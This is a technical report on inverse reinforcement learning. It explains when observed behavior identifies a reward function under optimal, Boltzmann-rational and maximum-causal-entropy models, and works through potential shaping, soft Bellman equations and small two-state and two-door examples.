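# Reward identifiability under Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy behavior models

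## Rewards, behavior and what it means to identify a reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and an algorithm looks for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward function from observed behavior. The examples in Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) include an engineer who has watched expert pilots fly a helicopter and wants a reward function from which a learning algorithm could reproduce their flying, and a labor economist who watches workers choose between job offers and wants the utility function behind their choices. Economists call their version of the problem dynamic discrete choice. Kang proves that, under suitable normalizations, it is the same probabilistic model as a version that machine learning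 researchers use.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the problem of identifying a reward from behavior to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone who sees only the optimal policy of a control system can recover the coefficients of its quadratic cost. They also explain why the reward is worth recovering. A copy of the agent's behavior is enough for imitation in the same environment, but predicting what the agent will do after the environment changes requires the reward, because the agent's decision rule will change too.

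### Markov decision processes

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. It receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a), and these probabilities depend on nothing earlier than the current state and action. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of a trajectory is the discounted total

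G = r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

A policy π describes the agent's behavior: π(a|s) is the probability that it picks a when it is in s. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from s under π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes a first and follows π afterwards. Two equations, named after Richard Bellman, tie them together:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V^π(s'), summed over next states,

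V^π(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q^π(s,a), summed over actions.

The advantage of an action a, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), is how much the agent gains by taking a now instead of letting π choose. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state, and a star marks its values. Since V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) over all actions, an action is optimal exactly when its optimal advantage, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), is zero.

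All the numerical examples use the same small MDP. It has two states, A and B, and each state has two actions, "go to A" and "go to B", which always succeed. Choosing "go to B" in B keeps the agent there. The discount factor is 0.5. The reward depends only on the state the agent is in when it acts, with r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 1.

An agent that stays in B forever collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, so V*(B) = 2. From A, the best it can do is move to B, earning nothing on that step, so V*(A) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The action values follow from the first Bellman equation.

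| State | Action | Q* | V* | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go to A | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A | go to B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | go to A | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| B | go to B | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The optimal policy is to choose "go to B" everywhere, and a wrong choice costs half a point in either state.

### The inverse map and the equivalence class

A behavior model describes how an agent turns values into choices, for example by always choosing the best action or by choosing better actions more often. Once the transition probabilities, discount factor and behavior model are fixed, each reward function determines the agent's behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the behavior, but several reward functions may produce the same behavior.

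That problem is separate from a shortage of data. Suppose an observer sees a somewhat random agent act in state A a hundred times, and the agent chooses "go to B" 73 times. The natural estimate of π(go to B|A) is 0.73, with a standard error of about 0.04. Ten thousand visits would reduce the error to about 0.004. Cao and colleagues estimate π by counting in this way, and they estimate the transition probabilities P similarly. Both estimates converge to the true values as long as every state and action keeps recurring. They then assume that π and P are known exactly and ask what an observer could conclude about the reward r.

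That second question is one of identification. If two rewards produce the same policy in the same environment, they also produce the same distribution over datasets, so no statistical method can distinguish them, however much behavior is observed. Kang stresses that this limit comes from the model rather than from a particular estimator. A better algorithm therefore doesn't help, but restricting the reward or observing behavior in a second environment might.

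Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalize the idea by treating the data source as a function f that maps a reward to what the observer sees in the limit of infinite data, here a policy. Two rewards belong to the same equivalence class when f returns the same output for both. With infinite data, the observer can learn which class contains the true reward, but not which member of the class it is. Behavior identifies the reward "up to X" when any two rewards in the same class differ by a transformation of type X and every transformation of type X keeps a reward in its class. Proving that some transformation leaves the policy unchanged establishes only the second condition, so the class may also contain rewards that this transformation can't reach.

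Whether a large class is a problem depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse and colleagues treat the intended use as a second function g of the reward, such as the function that returns an optimal policy. If all the rewards in a class of f give the same g, any of them will do for that purpose. A class that is harmless for one purpose can still lead to serious errors in another, and the two-state example below includes a case of each.

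### Potential shaping

One kind of ambiguity, known from work on the forward problem, arises under every behavior model in which the agent's choices depend on comparisons between returns. Designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, but the bonuses can lead to unintended behavior. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a simulated bicycle that should reach a goal. Each step costs 1, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, for a total of 1, so the bicycle earns more by circling than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes researchers who in 1998 saw a learning agent ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

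The repair is to charge for the way back exactly what the way forward paid. Assign a number ψ(s), the potential, to each state, and change the reward of a transition from s to s' by

ψ(s) − γψ(s').

This is potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) with the opposite sign, as γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so their Φ is −ψ. They proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

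The reason is a sum that telescopes. Over the first T steps of any trajectory, the shaping terms add up to

[ψ(s₀) − γψ(s₁)] + γ[ψ(s₁) − γψ(s₂)] + γ²[ψ(s₂) − γψ(s₃)] + … = ψ(s₀) − γ^T ψ(s_T).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. As T grows, the last term vanishes because γ is below 1 and ψ takes finitely many values, which leaves only ψ(s₀). (Where episodes can end, the potential of the final state has to be zero for the same cancellation to work.) Since ψ(s₀) doesn't depend on the agent's actions, every policy's value from a state s rises by the same ψ(s). Every Q^π(s,a) also rises by ψ(s), so advantages don't change. Optimal policies therefore stay optimal and, as Klassen points out, near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

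The simplest case is a constant potential. If ψ(s) = c/(1−γ) in every state, shaping adds c to every reward. For example, with γ = 0.5, shaping with ψ = 2 adds 1 to every reward.

A less obvious case uses the potential ψ = −V*, so ψ(A) = −1 and ψ(B) = −2. In state A, the new reward is 0 − 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0 for "go to B" and 0 − 1 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 for "go to A". The same sums in B also give 0 and −0.5. The shaped reward is therefore just the last column of the table, and it no longer shows that B is a good state to be in. Yet it ranks all policies as before. Starting from A, the return of always going to B falls from 1 to 0, and the return of always going to A also falls by 1, from 0 to −0.5 − 0.25 − … = −1.

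### Rewards that depend on the next state

The shaping term above mentions the next state s', whereas the reward r(s,a) does not. Many authors do let the reward depend on the whole transition, and write R(s,a,s'). As long as the dynamics stay fixed, the extra argument adds nothing. The agent chooses a before chance chooses s', so R enters the Bellman equation only through its average

r(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s').

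Skalse and colleagues call any change to R that preserves these averages S'-redistribution. Suppose the example's "go to B" were unreliable, landing in B with probability 0.8 and in A otherwise. A reward of 1 for landing in B, a reward of 4 for landing in A (0.2 × 4 = 0.8), and a flat reward of 0.8 for making the attempt would all have mean 0.8. All three would give every policy the same value, so no observer of the policy could tell them apart. Rewards on transitions that never happen can take any value.

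Writing rewards as r(s,a) removes this ambiguity, because there are no next-state rewards to redistribute. Potential shaping then takes the averaged form ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s')|s,a]. The rest of this report uses this convention.

The averaging is safe only while the dynamics stay the same. In the two-state example, the shaped reward's half-point penalty can be attached either to landing in A or to choosing the action "go to A". These are equivalent in the original environment, so no observer could distinguish the two rewards there, and either is enough to find an optimal policy. But suppose the actions are swapped, so that "go to A" leads to B and "go to B" leads to A. If the penalty is for landing in A, the agent learns to choose "go to A" and ends up in B, just as it would under the original reward. If the penalty is for the action, the agent keeps avoiding "go to A" and stays in A.

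This also explains why two results can look contradictory. Ng and colleagues showed that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve optimal policies when nothing further is assumed about the MDP. Cao and colleagues point out that once the dynamics P are fixed, shaping does not describe all the rewards that fit a given optimal policy. An observer who sees one agent in one environment faces a much larger set of candidates, because each reward only has to fit the policy under that environment's dynamics, while Ng and colleagues require a change to preserve optimal policies under every possible P.

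### Why optimal behavior reveals so little

The difference in size is easiest to see when the agent is a perfect optimizer. The usual illustration is a constant reward, r(A) = r(B) = c. Every policy in the example then earns 2c from every state, so every policy is optimal and a constant reward is consistent with any behavior. The zero reward is the special case c = 0.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state the derivation is short. Relabel the actions so that the observed policy always takes action 1, and let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that action and P_a the matrix under some other action a. The policy's values satisfy V = r + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ r, with I the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if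 no single deviation improves on it. The immediate reward r(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison, and only the next states matter: P₁V must be at least P_aV in every state. Substituting for V,

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a.

These are linear inequalities with zero on the right-hand side, so any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of any two solutions.

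In the example, the observed action is "go to B". The values are V(B) = 2r(B) and V(A) = r(A) + r(B), so the condition V(B) ≥ V(A) reduces to r(B) ≥ r(A). Perfect knowledge of an optimal policy thus narrows the pair (r(A), r(B)) from a plane to a half-plane. The optimal policy is the same whenever r(B) is above r(A), however large or small the gap. Requiring the policy to be the only optimal one rules out only the constant rewards, r(A) = r(B), which form the edge of the half-plane.

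Ng and Russell knew about this degeneracy, and one of their remedies was to pick, among the rewards that fit, the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from its alternatives. This yields a definite answer, but a different selection rule would have returned a different reward from the same behavior.

If rewards may depend on the action, still more of them are consistent with the same optimal behavior, though not all are. Cao and colleagues remark that one could give each optimal action any positive reward and every other action zero. This can fail when the positive rewards differ between states. For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and "go to B" earns 1 in state A and 0.1 in state B. Staying in B is then worth 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.2, while stepping back to A and returning to B for good is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.55, so the agent would leave B to collect the larger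 reward again. The construction works if the reward is the same positive number in both states, whatever that number is.

An observer can learn little about the reward from a perfect optimizer. Two states with two actions each allow only four deterministic policies, and the optimizer follows one of them unless there are ties. The observer learns which action is better in A and which is better in B, and would have to reconstruct four real numbers from those two facts. Small changes in the reward usually leave the policy unchanged, but it switches abruptly when the reward crosses a threshold where a different action becomes better.

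None of this requires the constant reward to be a good explanation of anything. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that frequent use of the constant-reward example gives the wrong impression that rewards are never identifiable. The example shows a weakness of assuming perfect optimality. If the agent instead chooses better actions more often but not always, and splits its choices evenly between equally good ones, a constant reward predicts an even split in both states. Observing the agent go to B 73% of the time then rules out a constant reward.

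## Optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators

To infer a reward from the fact that an agent goes to B 73% of the time, an observer needs a behavior model. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name the three assumptions behind most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximization. The last two are easy to confuse because both kinds of agent choose actions by the same formula, but they put different values into it.

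### Choosing better actions more often

An optimal demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q*(s,a). If several actions tie, the model doesn't specify how often the demonstrator takes each one.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every action with some probability:

π(a|s) = exp(Q*(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q*(s,b)/λ), summed over all actions b.

The temperature λ, a positive number, sets the amount of randomness. (Skalse and Abate write exp(βQ*) and call β the temperature, but a larger β makes choices less random, so their β is 1/λ.) The denominator cancels when one compares two actions:

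log [π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = [Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b)]/λ.

In the two-state example, "go to B" is better by 0.5 in either state. At λ = 0.5 the log odds are 1, so the agent goes to B with probability e/(e+1) = 0.731, which is the source of the 73% figure. At λ = 0.1 the probability is 0.993, and at λ = 5 it is 0.525.

The log odds between two actions don't depend on any third action. The psychologist Duncan Luce made this independence an axiom in 1959 and showed that it makes choice probabilities proportional to fixed weights, one for each option. Writing each weight as the exponential of a value gives the logit formula, which economists have used for one-off choices since the 1970s. Ramachandran and Amir applied the formula to sequential decisions in 2007, in their Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. They used it as the likelihood of an observed action given a reward, so they could update a prior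 over rewards with Bayes' rule.

Because Q* is computed assuming optimal play after the current action, a Boltzmann-rational agent plans as though it will make no further mistakes, even though it can make one at every step.

### The soft Bellman equations

The maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) demonstrator has no such blind spot. Its randomness is part of what it optimizes. Entropy measures how random a choice is:

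H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over actions.

It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, log n, if the agent spreads its choices evenly over n actions. The MCE agent chooses its policy to maximize

E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) + λ H(π(·|s_t)) ) ], summed over time steps.

To solve this, separate the current step from the rest. Let V(s') be the highest achievable value of the objective from the next state on, and define

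Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), summed over next states.

V and Q without a star are the soft values, and V* and Q* remain the ordinary ones. The entropy of the current choice is not in Q(s,a), because it depends on the whole set of probabilities rather than on the action that the agent happens to draw. What remains is a problem in a single state. The agent picks probabilities m(a) to maximize

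Σ m(a) Q(s,a) − λ Σ m(a) log m(a).

Let Z = Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) and p(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ)/Z. Taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) = λ log p(a) + λ log Z. Substituting this into the objective, and using the fact that the m(a) add up to 1, turns it into

λ log Z − λ Σ m(a) log [m(a)/p(a)].

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between m and p, which is never negative and is zero only when m = p. So the best choice is m = p, and the best achievable value is λ log Z. In full,

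V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ)/Z = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

The equations for Q and V are the soft Bellman equations, which replace the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equations with λ log Σ exp(·/λ). With n actions, V(s) lies between the largest Q(s,a) and that value plus λ log n, so the soft equations reduce to the ordinary ones as λ goes to zero.

Each equation refers to the other, but with a finite horizon they can be solved by working backward from the last step. With an infinite horizon, they can be solved by applying them repeatedly from any initial guess. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in the ordinary case. Each reward therefore determines unique soft values and a unique policy.

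In the two-state example with λ = 0.5, the soft values are V(A) = 1.313 and V(B) = 2.313. Both exceed the ordinary values, 1 and 2, by 0.313, because A and B offer the same choices. The difference between "go to A" and "go to B" is still 0.5, so the MCE agent goes to B with probability 0.731, as the Boltzmann-rational agent does. The two agents can behave differently only in an environment where some states offer more freedom than others.

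### Two doors

An agent chooses between two doors, and going through either one gives no reward. The left door leads to two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and the right door leads to two actions that both have reward 1. The episode ends after the agent takes one of these actions, there is no discounting, and λ = 1.

Under perfect play each door is worth 1, so the optimal agent is indifferent. The Boltzmann-rational agent uses the same values and splits its choices evenly. The soft values are

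V(left) = log(e + 1) = 1.313,

V(right) = log(e + e) = log(2e) = 1.693,

and the MCE agent therefore picks the right door with probability 2e/(2e + e + 1) = 0.594.

| Demonstrator | Picks the right door | Takes the better action behind the left door |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | any probability | 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.594 | 0.731 |

The choice behind each door is the last one, so the two random agents behave identically there. They differ only in how they choose between the doors. The right door's soft value is 0.380 higher than the left's, for two reasons. Behind the left door the agent will take the worse action 27% of the time, which lowers its expected reward by 0.269. The other 0.111 is the difference in entropy between the even split behind the right door (0.693) and the uneven choice behind the left one (0.582). An agent that foresaw its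 own mistakes but put no value on entropy would go right with probability 0.567.

Econometrics has a model that also gives 0.594, but its agent has no preference for randomness. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, McFadden developed the model for one-off choices in 1973 and Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. The agent is an ordinary optimizer, but its reward for an action is r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that the agent sees before it chooses and the observer never sees. If the shocks are fresh at every step, independent across actions, and follow a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution with mean zero and scale λ, then the expected value of the best option is λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), and to the observer the agent seems to choose a with probability exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). This is the equivalence that Kang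 proves. In this model, the entropy bonus is the average shock for the action the agent selects. Behind the right door, the agent can take whichever of two equal payments comes with the better shock, and having that choice is worth log 2 = 0.693 on average. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies, and they find an entropy bonus in the objective harder to justify than private shocks.

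### Weighting whole trajectories

The MCE model grew out of an earlier one that describes no step-by-step choices at all. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They assumed a linear reward r = θ·φ and looked for a probability distribution over complete routes whose feature expectations, such as miles of highway or number of left turns, matched those of the recorded trips. Many distributions match. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the one with the highest entropy, since it adds no preferences beyond those that the features require. For a deterministic environment this gives

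P(trajectory) ∝ exp(return),

or exp(return/λ) with an explicit temperature. Equally good routes are equally likely, and better routes are exponentially more likely.

They contrasted this with the Boltzmann-rational model using three equally good routes between two places. One route branches off at the start, while the other two share a first stretch and split later. Weighting whole routes gives each a probability of one third. The Boltzmann-rational driver sees two equally good turns at the start and picks each half the time, so the separate route gets 50% and the others get 25% each. Because this model divides probability only at the junctions where routes part, its most likely policy may not be the one with the highest reward.

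Whether one third is the better answer depends on whether the number of routes is meaningful. Replacing the two actions behind the right door with ten identical buttons, each giving a reward of 1, would raise the probability of picking that door from 0.594 to 0.88 if whole trajectories are weighted, although the agent would gain nothing from the extra buttons. The Boltzmann-rational agent would still pick it half the time. On the taxi data, at least, weighting whole routes predicted held-out trips somewhat better.

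The 0.594 is no coincidence. The two-door environment has four trajectories with weights e and 1 on the left and e and e on the right, so the right door gets 2e/(3e + 1) = 0.594, the same as for the MCE agent. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two models are identical whenever the dynamics are deterministic. The reason is a telescoping sum. Take a horizon of T steps without discounting and let V_t and Q_t be the soft values at step t, with V zero after the last step. The probability that an MCE agent takes the actions a₁, …, a_T is the product of its choice probabilities, and its logarithm is

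(1/λ) Σ [Q_t(s_t,a_t) − V_t(s_t)].

When each action has a certain outcome, Q_t(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}). The soft values of all intermediate states cancel, which leaves

(1/λ) [return − V₁(s₁)].

If every trajectory begins in the same state, V₁(s₁) is a constant, and the probability is proportional to exp(return/λ).

Both conditions matter. If chance picks the starting state and one normalizing constant covers all trajectories, the weights shift the starting distribution toward states with high soft values, as if the agent could influence where it starts. Discounting also breaks the cancellation. Weighting trajectories by the exponential of a discounted return describes an agent that discounts its rewards but not its entropy. At step t (counting from zero), its effective temperature is λ/γ^t, so its choices become more random over time.

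### When chance enters

Random transitions add a term to the sum. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a decomposition of the return shows what it is. For an MCE agent with a given start, the log probability of the actions becomes

(1/λ) { return − V₁(s₁) − Σ [V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − E V_{t+1}] },

where the expectation runs over the next states that could have followed s_t and a_t. Each square bracket measures luck, the amount by which the actual next state was better than the average one. The MCE model subtracts the luck, so a trajectory that ended well by accident doesn't count as evidence that the agent favored the actions in it.

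Ziebart, Maas and colleagues left the luck in. The exact maximum entropy distribution for random environments was generally intractable, so they assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behavior and used the approximation

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(return) × Π P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).

Suppose an agent with λ = 1 can take a sure payment of 1 or toss a fair coin that pays 2 or 0. Both options have an expected reward of 1, so the MCE agent chooses each with probability 0.5. The approximation gives the sure payment a weight of e = 2.718, the winning toss 0.5e² = 3.695 and the losing toss 0.5, so the agent tosses the coin with probability 4.195/6.913 = 0.607. It also implies that 88% of tosses win, although the coin is fair. This happens because the formula makes a high-reward trajectory more likely whether the reward came from the agent's choice or from chance.

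Their algorithm partly corrects this distortion. It extracts action probabilities from the weights and then simulates them with the true transition probabilities, so the coin is fair again, but the agent still tosses it 61% of the time. The distortion can also favor options with lower expected reward. For example, a one-in-ten chance of winning 5 has an expected reward of 0.5. An MCE agent would choose it over the sure payment with probability 0.378, but under the trajectory weights that probability is 0.853.

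In terms of Bellman equations, the weights replace the average over next states with

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + λ log Σ P(s'|s,a) exp(V(s')/λ).

Rare but excellent outcomes can dominate the logarithm of an average exponential, which is always at least the plain average. Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) derives the same equation by inferring which actions an agent probably took given that it acted optimally. It warns that the equation produces risk-seeking behavior, because conditioning on success changes beliefs about the dynamics as well as the actions. Levine's remedy is to allow only trajectory distributions that keep the true transition probabilities, which restores the soft Bellman equations.

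### What "causal" means

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, changed the entropy instead. The usual conditional probability of an action sequence given a state sequence is a product of terms

P(a_t | s₁, …, s_T, a₁, …, a_{t−1}),

in which each action depends on all the states, including those that come later. The causally conditioned probability stops at the present:

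P(a_t | s₁, …, s_t, a₁, …, a_{t−1}).

Causal entropy is the expected negative logarithm of the product of these terms. In a Markov decision process, it equals the expected sum of the policy's entropies in the states the agent visits, which also appears in the MCE objective (apart from discounting).

Causal entropy and conditional entropy differ in the coin example. Suppose the agent tosses the coin half the time. Only a toss can yield 2 or 0, so anyone who sees the final state can tell whether the agent tossed, and the entropy of the choice given the whole sequence of states is zero. But the causal entropy is log 2, because the agent had to choose before it knew the outcome. Causal entropy is never below conditional entropy, since conditioning on more information can't increase uncertainty.

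Causal entropy also differs from the total entropy of a trajectory. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the total is the sum of the causal entropy of the actions and the entropy of the transitions. The coin adds another log 2 to the total whenever the agent tosses it. An agent that maximized reward plus total entropy would treat this as extra reward and toss with probability 2/3. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the general problem that such a policy heads for the most unpredictable parts of the environment.

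Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey prove that maximizing causal entropy subject to matching feature expectations yields the soft Bellman equations derived above, with λ = 1 and r = θ·φ. The weights θ are the multipliers that enforce the match, and we discuss later when they are unique. Entropy is maximized here so that the observer assumes no more than the data show, which doesn't require the agent to value randomness. They also prove that, when the dynamics are known, the MCE policy has the smallest worst-case logarithmic loss over the behaviors that match the features, among all ways of predicting actions from past information. The 2008 approach to random environments has no such guarantee. Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), presents the principle as a general tool for settings in which information arrives over time, including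 games.

### Is the trajectory model myopic?

Cao and colleagues criticize trajectory weights more sharply, remarking that methods based on them tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, one that considers only its immediate reward. They compare the factors that each step contributes to the probability of a trajectory, which are π(a|s) under a soft-optimal agent and exp(r(s,a)) in the weighted version. Matching these factors suggests that π(a|s) is proportional to exp(r(s,a)).

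The two doors can test this because neither has a reward of its own. A myopic agent would pick each door half the time, but under the trajectory weights it goes right with probability 0.594. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues compute an action's probability by summing the weights of all trajectories that begin with it, working backward from the end, so later rewards count. Matching the products factor by factor is a mistake because the weights are normalized once over whole trajectories rather than at each step.

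So the remark is wrong about how an agent in this model chooses. According to the appendix of the same paper, the model matches a soft-optimal agent when transitions are deterministic. The remark does hold for one reward that an observer might recover, which gives every action a reward of log π(a|s). The right door would get −0.521 and the left door −0.901, and the actions behind them would be scored the same way. The return of each trajectory would then be the logarithm of its probability, so the weights would reproduce the observed behavior exactly. Every soft value would be zero, so a myopic agent would act the same way.

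With random transitions, the observer may be unable to avoid a reward of this kind. Cao and colleagues consider fitting trajectory weights, with rewards that may vary over time, to unlimited data from a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1. The best fit is Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s), up to a constant at each time step. Under this reward, soft values are the same in every state, so the weights don't favor transitions to higher-value states and the fit matches the true transition probabilities. The fitted reward equals the agent's own, up to those constants, only if the agent's soft value doesn't depend on the state. Otherwise it explains the behavior in the original environment but may mispredict what the agent would do under different transition probabilities.

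## Why a soft-optimal policy fixes the reward up to potential shaping

An MCE demonstrator chooses an action with probability exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). An observer who knows λ and the policy can therefore recover the soft advantage of every action, Q(s,a) − V(s) = λ log π(a|s), which is much more than a perfect optimizer reveals. The soft advantage is still not the reward, because Q(s,a) combines the immediate reward with the discounted value of what follows, and the agent's choices depend only on the total. An action may be likely because its immediate reward is high or because it leads to valuable states, and the policy looks the same in both cases. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy determines the reward exactly up to potential shaping.

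### One reward for every soft value

Take a policy π that gives every action positive probability in every state (a later section explains why this matters), and let v be any function of the state. The theorem says that exactly one reward has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')|s,a].

At most one reward r can have a given soft-optimal policy π and soft value v. Any such reward satisfies λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s')|s,a]. Solving for r gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a].

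The harder part is to show that this reward really does have v as its soft value, since v was arbitrary. Let V be the soft value of the reward in the formula. Substituting the reward into the soft Bellman equation V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) gives

V(s) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(γ E[V(s') − v(s')|s,a]/λ), summed over actions.

Write g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ for the gap between the two functions. Then

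exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ E[g(s')|s,a]).

A gap of zero everywhere solves this equation. To rule out other solutions, we look at the state where g is smallest. By Jensen's inequality, an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so the right-hand side is at least exp(γ × an average of g), where the average runs over actions and next states. Any average of g is at least its minimum, so min g ≥ γ min g. Since γ is below 1, a negative minimum would violate this, so g is at least zero everywhere.

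Cao and colleagues apply Jensen's inequality to the average over next states, at the state where the gap g between V and v is largest. This gives exp(γE[g(s')]) ≤ E[exp(γg(s'))] ≤ exp(γ max g). Hence max g ≤ γ max g, so max g cannot be positive. The gap is zero, so V equals v and the soft-optimal policy exp((Q − V)/λ) equals π.

Every exponent on the right lies between γ min g and γ max g, so g(s) does too, and both bounds follow without Jensen's inequality. The proof requires discounting, which shrinks any gap by a factor of γ at each step.

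### From the soft value to potential shaping

Now suppose that two rewards r₁ and r₂ have the same soft-optimal policy, with soft values v₁ and v₂. Writing the formula for each and subtracting cancels the logarithm:

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = ψ(s) − γ E[ψ(s')|s,a], where ψ = v₁ − v₂.

The two rewards therefore differ by potential shaping. Conversely, shaping a reward with any ψ raises both Q(s,a) and V(s) by ψ(s), so their difference and the policy stay the same. Hence the policy identifies the reward up to potential shaping. Kang credits the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar with proving this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

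In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) approached the question from the forward problem, because they wanted to reuse the solution of one task when the reward changes. Their agent is penalized for departing from a reference policy π₀, so log π(a|s) becomes log [π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] in the formula, while the shaping terms stay the same. They conclude that a change in reward leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged if and only if it is potential shaping. The "only if" part is slightly too strong as worded, because they let rewards depend on the next state, and S'-redistribution then also leaves the policy unchanged. It does hold for the averaged reward r(s,a).

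### Counting the unknowns

A parameter count agrees with the theorem. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward has |S||A| entries. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. That leaves |S| numbers free, one value v(s) for each state.

The count alone only suggests the answer, since some choices of v might be impossible, or different choices might give the same reward. The theorem shows that every choice of v is possible. Discounting ensures that different choices give different rewards: if two choices differing by ψ gave the same reward, then ψ(s) = γE[ψ(s')|s,a] everywhere, so the largest absolute value of ψ would be at most γ times itself, and ψ would be zero. All |S| directions therefore change the reward, and one of them adds the same constant to every entry.

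The policy leaves a fraction 1/|A| of the reward's dimensions undetermined, which is half with two actions and 1% with a hundred. Adding actions shrinks this fraction, but adding states doesn't, because each new state adds its own unknown value.

To illustrate the gap numerically, Cao and colleagues drew a random reward for an MDP with 10 states and 5 actions and computed the soft-optimal policy with λ = 1 and γ = 0.95. They gave the exact policy and transition probabilities to a gradient-based algorithm that fitted a reward and a soft value together. The reward has 50 entries, and the policy leaves 10 degrees of freedom undetermined. From six random initializations, the algorithm drove its loss close to zero, and the fitted policy was off by only a few ten-thousandths. The fitted rewards still differed from the true one, and sampling error can't explain the difference because the algorithm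 used exact probabilities rather than samples.

### The two-state example

In the two-state example, let λ = 1. The same choices are available in both states and B pays 1 more, so V(B) − V(A) = 1. The discount factor is 0.5, so "go to B" has the higher Q by 0.5, and the agent goes to B with probability e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1) = 0.622 from either state. The soft Bellman equation in A is

V(A) = log [exp(0.5 V(A)) + exp(0.5 V(B))] = 0.5 V(A) + log(1 + e^0.5).

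The last term is 0.974, so V(A) = 1.948 and V(B) = 2.948.

An observer who knows the policy has two probabilities with which to determine four reward entries. Their logarithms are −0.474 for going to B and −0.974 for going to A. Each choice of v turns them into a different reward:

| State | Action | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | v(A) = 1.948, v(B) = 2.948 | v(A) = 2, v(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go to A | −0.974 | 0 | 0.026 |
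| A | go to B | −0.474 | 0 | 1.526 |
| B | go to A | −0.974 | 1 | −1.974 |
| B | go to B | −0.474 | 1 | −0.474 |

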